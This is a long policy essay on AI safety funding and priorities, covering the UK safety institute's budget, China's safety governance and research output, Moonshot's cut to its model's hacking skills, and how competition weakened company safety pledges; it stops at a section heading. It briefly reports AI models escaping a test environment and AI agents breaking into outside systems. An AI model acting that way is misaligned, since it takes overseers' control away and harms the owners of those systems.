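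In June 2026 the government put its investment in British AI companies and hardware at £1.6 billion, more than four times the £360 million now promised to UK AISI, although the two sums may cover different years. HM Treasury described the increase in the institute's funding as paying for testing, research and technical standards, so it is not reserved for alignment. A quarter of the increase would be enough for another round of grants the size of the Alignment Project, if the institute decides to hold one.

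## How China's political priorities affect its safety research

China publishes no equivalent of the British safety institute's budget, so outsiders have to judge its priorities from speeches, rules, counts of research papers and company disclosures. Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese leaders began to speak publicly about keeping AI under human control, and Chinese researchers published far more on the safety of advanced AI. It is less clear that political priorities caused the increase in research.

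### How a priority passes from the Party to a laboratory

Communist Party leaders set broad themes in speeches and in study sessions of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. Government agencies turn these themes into plans and rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet.

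The CAC does much of its AI work through TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC issued rules on generative AI, then relied on TC260's yearly updates to a national safety framework instead of issuing new binding rules. State-backed institutes also pass on priorities. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, CAICT, a government think tank that tests AI models, has a lot of influence because it helps lead an industry alliance. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support Chinese industry and make technical breakthroughs, but it has also built safety tests.

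The idea that people might lose control of AI shows how this works. In September 2024, the first version of the framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second version, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. President Xi told a conference in Shanghai that July that AI should "always remain under human control". A third version of the framework came out in September, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and tracks Chinese work on it.)

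The warning appeared in a technical document almost two years before Xi's speech, so ideas also pass from technical experts to political leaders. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points to an interview with law professor Zhang Linghan on how experts shaped amendments to the rules on generative AI.

Political pressure weakens by the time it reaches a laboratory. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Xi's speech probably makes it easier for a professor to justify a project on loss of control, but it comes with no funding.

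### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for a very wide range of dangers. On 7 July 2026 the NDRC set out five aims for the AI industry up to 2030, with innovation first and keeping AI "safe and controllable" fifth, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). The three risks the NDRC named were data misuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information, although it also said people must control AI. None of these risks requires research on how a very capable model might deceive its developers. This is a better sign of what the government will pay for than the order of its aims, which is weak evidence.

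In China, AI safety also includes political stability. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, and that a substantial part of its tests for AI models measures agreement with the Party's definitions of safety. The human rights group HRIC (2026) describes a report that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Under such rules, a chatbot has a safety problem if it helps someone make a bomb or if it gives a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

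Engineers can use some of the same methods to censor a chatbot and to prevent its misuse. They can filter the training data, train the model to refuse requests, and then attack it to see whether the refusals hold. Censorship therefore gives Chinese companies a reason to employ people with skills that help prevent misuse, but much less reason to study whether an AI agent would hide its mistakes or resist being switched off. Compliance Week notes that the government's existing security assessment checks a model's outputs, but not whether it has dangerous abilities. Inspectors already collect information about training data and safety controls, so regulators could add tests of those abilities by writing new standards.

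### The main signals since 2025

The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. *AI Safety in China* reported that the main themes were practical applications, self-reliance and AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". These themes were not new, but the session was a strong sign that the leadership was paying closer attention to AI, possibly because of DeepSeek's success. The leadership was interested in capability as well as safety, and a few days later Xi visited a Shanghai centre for start-ups that build and apply large models.

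On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, along with safety standards and ethics rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could apply both during a model's training and after customers start using it, and companies would need research to meet them at both stages. But 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI law. In March the justice minister had talked about speeding up research on one, and on 31 July the NDRC had promised to speed up the law itself, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). An earlier revision of the Cybersecurity Law is a reason for caution, because *AI Safety in China* found that its new clause on AI created no legal requirements.

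On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical problems of governing AI worldwide. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

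The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, most of which concerns slow international rule-making, rivalry between states and the gap between rich and poor countries. 青原 recommends developing tools to detect risks and trace software flaws, but proposes neither a budget nor a slowdown, and suggests that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had a foreign audience in mind. *AI Safety in China* reported that a state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, and one essay does not show that the government has changed its view.

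### How many papers, and who writes them

Concordia counts the papers on frontier AI safety published by Chinese researchers each month. The topics include removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models seek power. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and named 11 key groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. Concordia's July 2026 report counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

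Output therefore grew by nearly 60% in ten months and almost fourfold in about two years. The ten-month figure compares two single months, which conference deadlines can distort. But it fits the longer trend, which Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* traces back to a couple of papers a month in 2023.

The number of safety papers at the leading international machine-learning conferences also rose steeply over the same period. Concordia's figures show that China took part in this growth, but they don't show that its safety research grew faster than its capability research. Testing that would require counting China's other AI papers by the same method.

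By 2026 Concordia had listed 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab helped write about one paper in ten. The large role of universities affects what the research can cover, because academics usually study models that a company has already released. Chinese academics have an unusual advantage because many leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run or modify them. A university team can therefore examine a model's inner workings without asking the developer.

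### Why the money is hard to see

A count of papers does not show how many people work in safety research or who pays them. Much of the money probably passes through the ordinary budgets of universities, state-backed laboratories and companies, where a safety project looks like any other computer science project.

Charitable giving is easier to measure, but nobody has separated out the share that goes to AI safety. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) went to scientific research of every kind. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money".

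Chinese politics affects who can do safety research, even when officials have no view on the research itself. A foreign foundation that wants to fund work in China must register an office there or find a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Coefficient Giving can approve a large grant within two weeks, but it could hardly work that quickly in China. Corvino argues that these rules and the shortage of philanthropy favour established institutions, while companies that sell safety services depend on customers. A researcher therefore has few places to study a danger that interests neither universities nor customers.

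Experts can still create organisations inside the system. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). They presented it as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) considered it pivotal for Chinese policy on frontier AI, but expected it to face substantial obstacles at home and growing tension abroad.

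### What companies do

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, is the clearest example of a Chinese company giving up some capability for safety. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Before publishing the weights, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general coding material. It did this so that its open weights would not push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

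Moonshot tested the effect by asking several models to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

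The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, Moonshot's previous model, so the public still received a far better hacking tool. Someone who downloads the model could also retrain it on the missing material.

By Moonshot's count, the version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's model, but the released version does not. This fits the company's stated aim, but that aim limits each model only relative to what others have released, so Moonshot can publish a stronger model whenever a rival does. If every company followed this policy, none would move the frontier on its own, but one careless competitor could raise the limit for all of them.

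Moonshot also had political reasons for caution. About a week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before that, but FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) noted reports in July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, so the company could have anticipated the rules. K3 had also drawn attention in August by escaping a British test environment. The timing doesn't show whether Moonshot was motivated by fear of regulation, embarrassment or sincere worry about misuse.

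ByteDance, which owns TikTok, shows why a department's name is poor evidence of safety work. In August 2026 it reportedly created an AI data and safety department at the same level as its main model-building team. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reported that the department grew out of a data team and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning data for ByteDance's models. Those tasks mostly make the models more capable.

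Chinese companies have considerable freedom in how they handle AI safety. According to Zhang Linghan's interview, Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. The state-affiliated think tank that played down loss of control also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In May 2026, Concordia reported that, in its tests of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

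### What a shortage of chips does to safety work

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A shortage of computing power could easily reduce safety research. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 10 for safety. If export controls leave it with 60, and it needs 55 to keep up with competitors and serve customers, 5 remain for safety. A 40% cut in the company's computing power would then halve the amount it uses for safety.

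A shortage of computing power need not have this effect, because much safety research uses little of it. Filtering cyberattack material out of a dataset, for example, takes far less computing power than training the model. The number of Chinese safety papers also rose steeply while the controls were in force. But most of the key safety groups are at universities, and the shortage may hurt more inside companies, where researchers need to run computing-heavy tests on unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check this unless Chinese companies publish what share of their research computing goes to safety, as Anthropic did for one week.

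The shortage of computing power may also have helped researchers outside the companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes open models among the areas in which China is working around its limited computing power. If the shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights, it has given safety researchers everywhere better access to strong models. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by AI agents after more restricted American models had proved less useful. Open weights also help attackers, and a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

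Export controls may do more damage to joint research. 青原 argues that the controls have eroded trust between the great powers and made it harder to cooperate on assessing risks. A Party journal has an interest in blaming American policy, but the argument is plausible, because Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to hold back their industry have reason to suspect that a proposal to inspect Chinese models has the same aim. The Straits Times reported in a September headline that *Global Times*, a state newspaper, had dismissed Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic.

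### Whether rivalry or concern with control has the stronger effect

Chinese officials have given up some political control before to avoid slowing AI development. After ChatGPT appeared, they drafted a rule requiring all training data to comply with censorship. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the rule would have set Chinese companies back by months, because their models learned from foreign websites, and that it never took effect in that form. If the Party would relax a rule on political content to avoid falling behind, it might be even more willing to relax one on loss of control over AI.

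But rivalry does not always have that effect. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership sees China's technology and economy compared with other countries'. On this view, success in AI could make leaders more willing to regulate it, because they would worry less about falling behind. That would fit the stronger language on safety after DeepSeek's breakthrough, although officials also had more to worry about as models became more capable in 2026.

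Rivalry with America can also give Chinese officials reasons to support safety. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, treated loss of control as a real danger and blamed America's neglect of safety for the break-in at Hugging Face. It called for better safeguards but rejected any halt to development. In September the minister of state security warned that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. As in Washington, such fears lead officials to favour work on cyberattacks over research on how models acquire their goals.

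The recent speeches probably did not cause most of the growth in Chinese safety research. Monthly output had already more than doubled by June 2025, only two months after the Politburo session, and researchers usually need longer than that to plan and finish a paper. The 2024 framework came early enough to have had an effect, but so did the release of powerful models that anyone could study and the example of researchers abroad. Cognitive Revolution describes a gathering in China where speakers named Western safety research hubs as examples for their own and presented work that built on Redwood Research, UK AISI and similar groups. They might have done similar work even if their government had never mentioned loss of control.

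Companies' plans will be a better test of the government's concern than another count of papers. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That could hasten the kind of rapid self-improvement that the *Qiushi* essay warned about. Neither the essay nor the existing framework requires Zhipu to wait until researchers know how to control such self-improvement.

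## How commercial competition affects safety work inside companies

Zhipu will mostly decide for itself how carefully to train its next model, and the leading American companies have nearly as much freedom. Laws in California and the European Union now require them to publish safety plans, but executives still choose how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get and how long they may test a model before release. Competition has clearly weakened companies' promises about dangerous models, but there is much less evidence that it has reduced their safety research.

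### What safety work costs a company

Time is usually the most expensive thing a safety team needs. Suppose a new model will earn a company an extra $100 million a week. Delaying its release by four weeks for testing would cost up to $400 million in lost or postponed revenue, while employing fifty testers for those weeks, at $500,000 a year each, would cost about $2 million. A chief executive who would gladly double the testing team may still refuse to give it another month.

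Competition affects safety work mainly by reducing the time available for it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, after allowing months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster. Both accounts may be true, but some tests are hard to speed up. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) wrote that more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

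Customers compete with researchers for computing power when chips are short. Investors want growth, which affects hiring. Epoch AI found that the share of sales and related jobs among Anthropic's open positions rose from 17% to 31% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to 28%. Sales had become the largest hiring category at both. These figures are only a rough sign of priorities, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a company can add sales staff without losing safety researchers.

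Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It describes some safety work as hard to fund because that work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

### Which safety work pays for itself

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A business that lets an AI agent read its email needs the agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in messages, so research on such attacks helps a developer win contracts. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons mostly protects people other than the customer, and honest biologists notice it only when it wrongly blocks an answer.

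Anthropic built such filters anyway, and it largely credits its own framework. The version at the time required the filters before the company could release a sufficiently capable model, so staff had to develop them to launch the product. Because of this internal rule, the company moved resources to work that customers would probably not have paid for.

Protecting models from theft is only partly in a company's commercial interest. A stolen model costs its developer money, so every company has a reason to guard against ordinary thieves. Stopping a foreign intelligence service is far harder, and much of the benefit goes to the public. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic kept its existing security measures but made protection against state-backed thieves a recommendation for the whole industry instead of its own promise.

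Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe the underlying problem as a market failure. When someone uses an AI tool to make fake sexual images of a woman, she is harmed even though she was never the developer's customer, and the price of the tool does not include her loss. They add that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one, and that governments face a similar choice when they regard AI as strategically important. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, so this view of the incentives is widely shared, but the report does not measure how much safety work companies have given up. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on whether the voluntary safety measures that companies have chosen work in the long term.

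### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

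The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the later total. OpenAI did not say how it would spread the promised computing power over the four years, and it published no figures that would have let outsiders check whether it kept the promise.

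Competition is a plausible reason for the failure. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI needed chips to serve a fast-growing number of customers and to stay ahead of Google. But conflict inside the company may also have contributed. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. A team led by Sutskever might have struggled for resources even without competition from other companies.

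### Staff and research since 2025

By Olson's count, safety staff make up about 3.4% of the workforce at four leading companies, but their numbers vary widely between companies. Mentat reports about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. All four companies compete for much the same customers and researchers, so competition alone cannot explain that gap. Leaders' priorities must also matter a great deal.

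Companies also score very differently in outside assessments. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh place in the index, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks and several reviewers share its concerns, which may have lowered the grades but is less likely to have changed the order of the companies.

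It is harder to tell whether safety research is gaining or losing priority inside companies. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research computing covers one week, so it cannot show a trend. *How much of AI labs research is safety* found that safety's share of publications was falling at Anthropic and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. Yet safety researchers at DeepMind told the analyst that it was getting harder to obtain resources or permission to publish. Anthropic's share may have fallen because its product teams began to publish more, not because its safety research shrank.

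### What companies may do if rivals are careless

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026, and several let the company do less if its rivals do not take similar precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic's clause grew from a narrow exception into the main principle of its policy. The other companies' clauses described below date from 2025.

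| Framework | When the company may do less | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe | AI must be useful in the defence |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must urge the US government to regulate the danger |
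| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | If other developers do not adopt similar protections | No fixed test |
| Meta, February 2025 | If other available tools already make the same catastrophe possible | Meta must judge that its model gives no unique help |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it adds little overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
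| Anthropic, February 2026 | From the start, because the strongest safeguards are only recommendations | Anthropic must hold back if it has a clear lead, and match its rivals if all of them are demonstrably safe |

These clauses have a sensible rationale. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, another company's filter prevents little harm and still frustrates chemists who use its model. But a company that counts only the danger it adds can usually conclude that the addition is small. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1%, and five companies in turn relax their safeguards because each would add only one percentage point. The chance is then 6%.

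Of the 2025 clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI's offers the best protection against a race to lower standards, because the company must announce that it is using the clause and remain safer than that rival. Google's wording is weaker, because two companies that each wait for the other to adopt a safeguard may both go without it.

Anthropic's 2026 promise to match its rivals has a similar weakness. It applies only when *all* competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the danger, so it lapses if even one of them cannot. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor has shown to be affordable. This second promise applies even when other rivals are careless, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model.

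### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its framework as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the framework and dropped that commitment.

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

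Anthropic also gave other reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. American politics had become hostile to regulation. Some of the safeguards that future models would need might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited the example of RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND calls "currently not possible".

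Companies rarely name competition so plainly as a reason for weakening a safety promise. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reported that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation. However, it is more comfortable for a company to blame its rivals than its own ambitions. The Pentagon issued its ultimatum to Anthropic on the same day, but this probably did not prompt the change, because that dispute was about military uses and the company is unlikely to have rewritten a 19-page policy in a day.

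Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it already used. It also promised to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model.

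The new policy could also lower the priority of safety research without anyone cutting a budget. When a missing safeguard could stop a launch, managers had a strong reason to fund the team building it. Missing one of the new goals would embarrass Anthropic but would not stop a release. Williams and Freund suggest the company could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would have replaced some of the lost pressure to fund safety work, at fairly low cost.

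They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Axios reported that by July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. But the other three had adopted their competitor clauses a year before Anthropic's decision, so the finding only partly supports this fear.

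### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic warns about AI that builds better AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

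Anthropic's filing for its share sale supports the first charge. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that self-improving AI is the company's core business plan and that it expects to lose to rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. The company told investors that it would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone.

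The second charge is accurate, but its claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new policy with a long explanation on the day it took effect. Williams and Freund make a better criticism, that Anthropic had let people believe its original commitment was firmer than it was. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it sought changes to California's SB 1047 that reduced the state's power to act before a disaster, but in 2025 it endorsed a later California safety law, SB 53.

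Max Tegmark signed the statement and also chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers had four months earlier ranked Anthropic first. The ranking and the statement are compatible, because the safest company in an industry can still be unsafe. The statement did not seem to deter investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it passed 1,000 signatures within a week, while the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a world record.

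### How dangerous experts think competition is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

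Competition between developers or states scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and about a 7% chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This was one of the largest drops for any risk. Five other risks stayed above 10% even with those efforts.

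The experts may therefore consider competition easier to manage than most of the other major dangers. But a high estimate also has more room to fall. The study also did not specify the safeguards, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones. When they chose their top three concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common answers. Perhaps this is because competition does harm by making other dangers more likely, such as the release of a model that helps terrorists.

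The percentages are opinions rather than tested forecasts. People who study AI risks are probably more worried than other AI experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low for this industry, at less than 7% of Anthropic's value when it went public.

### What pushes companies towards safety

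A reputation for safety can attract staff and customers. Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little interest in the institute's survey at first, but five of the nine completed it in 2026. But a company can improve its reputation by answering surveys and publishing policies, which costs much less than delaying a model.

Business customers can check reliability for themselves and leave if a product fails. Mistral, a French company that got a failing grade, told Axios that customers can build their own safety controls into its open models. This suits a bank that wants to protect its data, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants to use a model without controls.

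If courts made developers pay for harm to strangers, companies would have to take those people into account. Bengio and colleagues explain that this is difficult because victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and because the developer can share the blame with the firms that built and deployed the application and with the user. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, which may begin to settle who is responsible.

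Insurers could reward careful companies with lower premiums, but they have few past claims for calculating the risk. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their business policies. An uninsured company must pay for its own accidents, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it has no insurer checking its work.

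AI researchers have more power over their employers than most workers do, because they are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites the 2018 Google protests but also finds signs that resistance to military work has since weakened. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a joint call for ways to slow development. But staff do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and many of them were about to sell company shares.

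Unlike the other forces, the law can bind every competitor at once, so a careful company loses less by obeying. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal purposes, so the policy it changed in February remains voluntary. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company earning an extra $100 million a week from a new model would make in less than two hours.

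The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. The developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. In the same example, that maximum equals the cost of a three-week delay, so rushing a release isn't worthwhile if the company expects the regulator to catch it. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies expect to be caught.

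### Whether a careful company has to stay at the frontier

Anthropic argues that it can do more for safety by building the most capable models than by not competing. Some research requires such models, and the company that develops them is the first to see their dangers. Competitors and legislators are also more likely to copy a commercially successful company. Anthropic also argues that if careful people left the industry, less careful ones would build the same systems a little later.

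The best evidence for this claim is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund say such frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A small research group could have proposed the idea but not shown that a leading company could follow it and still sell its products.

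One argument against a careful company competing with the leading developers is that it can make them less careful just by keeping up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is closer behind. A
 second concern is that the company has to keep raising money and selling products, which may change the company more than the company changes the industry. Anthropic's experience gives some support to both concerns. It set out to start what it called a "race to the top", and after two and a half years it cited competition as a reason to give up its strongest promise.

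Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he does not know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". Williams and Freund, writing from a friendlier position, similarly argue that if competition prevents a company from being careful alone, it should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, they thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own argument required.

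The claim cannot be tested directly because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. The evidence supports it fairly well on published policies, since other companies copied Anthropic's framework, but poorly on restraint, since none has publicly given up a lead because of Anthropic's example. The most useful test may be Anthropic's remaining promise to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead and cannot show that the model is safe. Anthropic itself will decide whether its lead is large enough for the promise to apply, and the promise lapses once it believes the lead is gone.

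## How incidents and public alarm raised the priority of safety in 2026

Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive asked the whole AI industry to slow down. In those months, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help find ways to control the pace of AI development. By December, six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other of AI accidents, and company leaders were asking Congress for laws. Safety received far more official attention than a year earlier, but almost none of these steps funded research.

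### When alarm turns into lasting money

Two theories from political science help explain why alarm sometimes changes budgets and sometimes produces only speeches. John Kingdon set out one in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in and around the US government about health and transport. He found that three things develop largely separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists draft, and the political mood, including who holds office. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or an election brings the three together. It usually closes quickly, so specialists seldom have time to write a new proposal and instead push one they already have.

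Suppose AI agents shut down a hospital. According to Kingdon's theory, the accident would lead to lasting funding for safety research only if someone had already drafted a spending proposal and the people who control the budget wanted it. If the only finished proposal were for audits, the accident would probably lead to audits instead.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs's essay on American environmental politics, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in which specialists worry about a problem for years before an alarming event makes the public notice it. People are eager to solve it until they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Then they lose interest, and another issue replaces it. Downs expected this pattern for problems that do little daily harm to most people and come from arrangements that benefit many of them. Accidents with AI agents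 have fit that description well so far.

Downs also noticed that organisations and programmes founded during the alarm usually outlive it. An institute with its own staff and budget has people who will defend it, whereas a promise to hold meetings can lapse unnoticed. Both theories therefore suggest that safety research gains lasting funding if supporters get it into a law or a budget before interest fades, but neither predicts how long they have. Kingdon's theory is also hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the mood or the proposal not being right.

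### Agents that attacked the wrong targets

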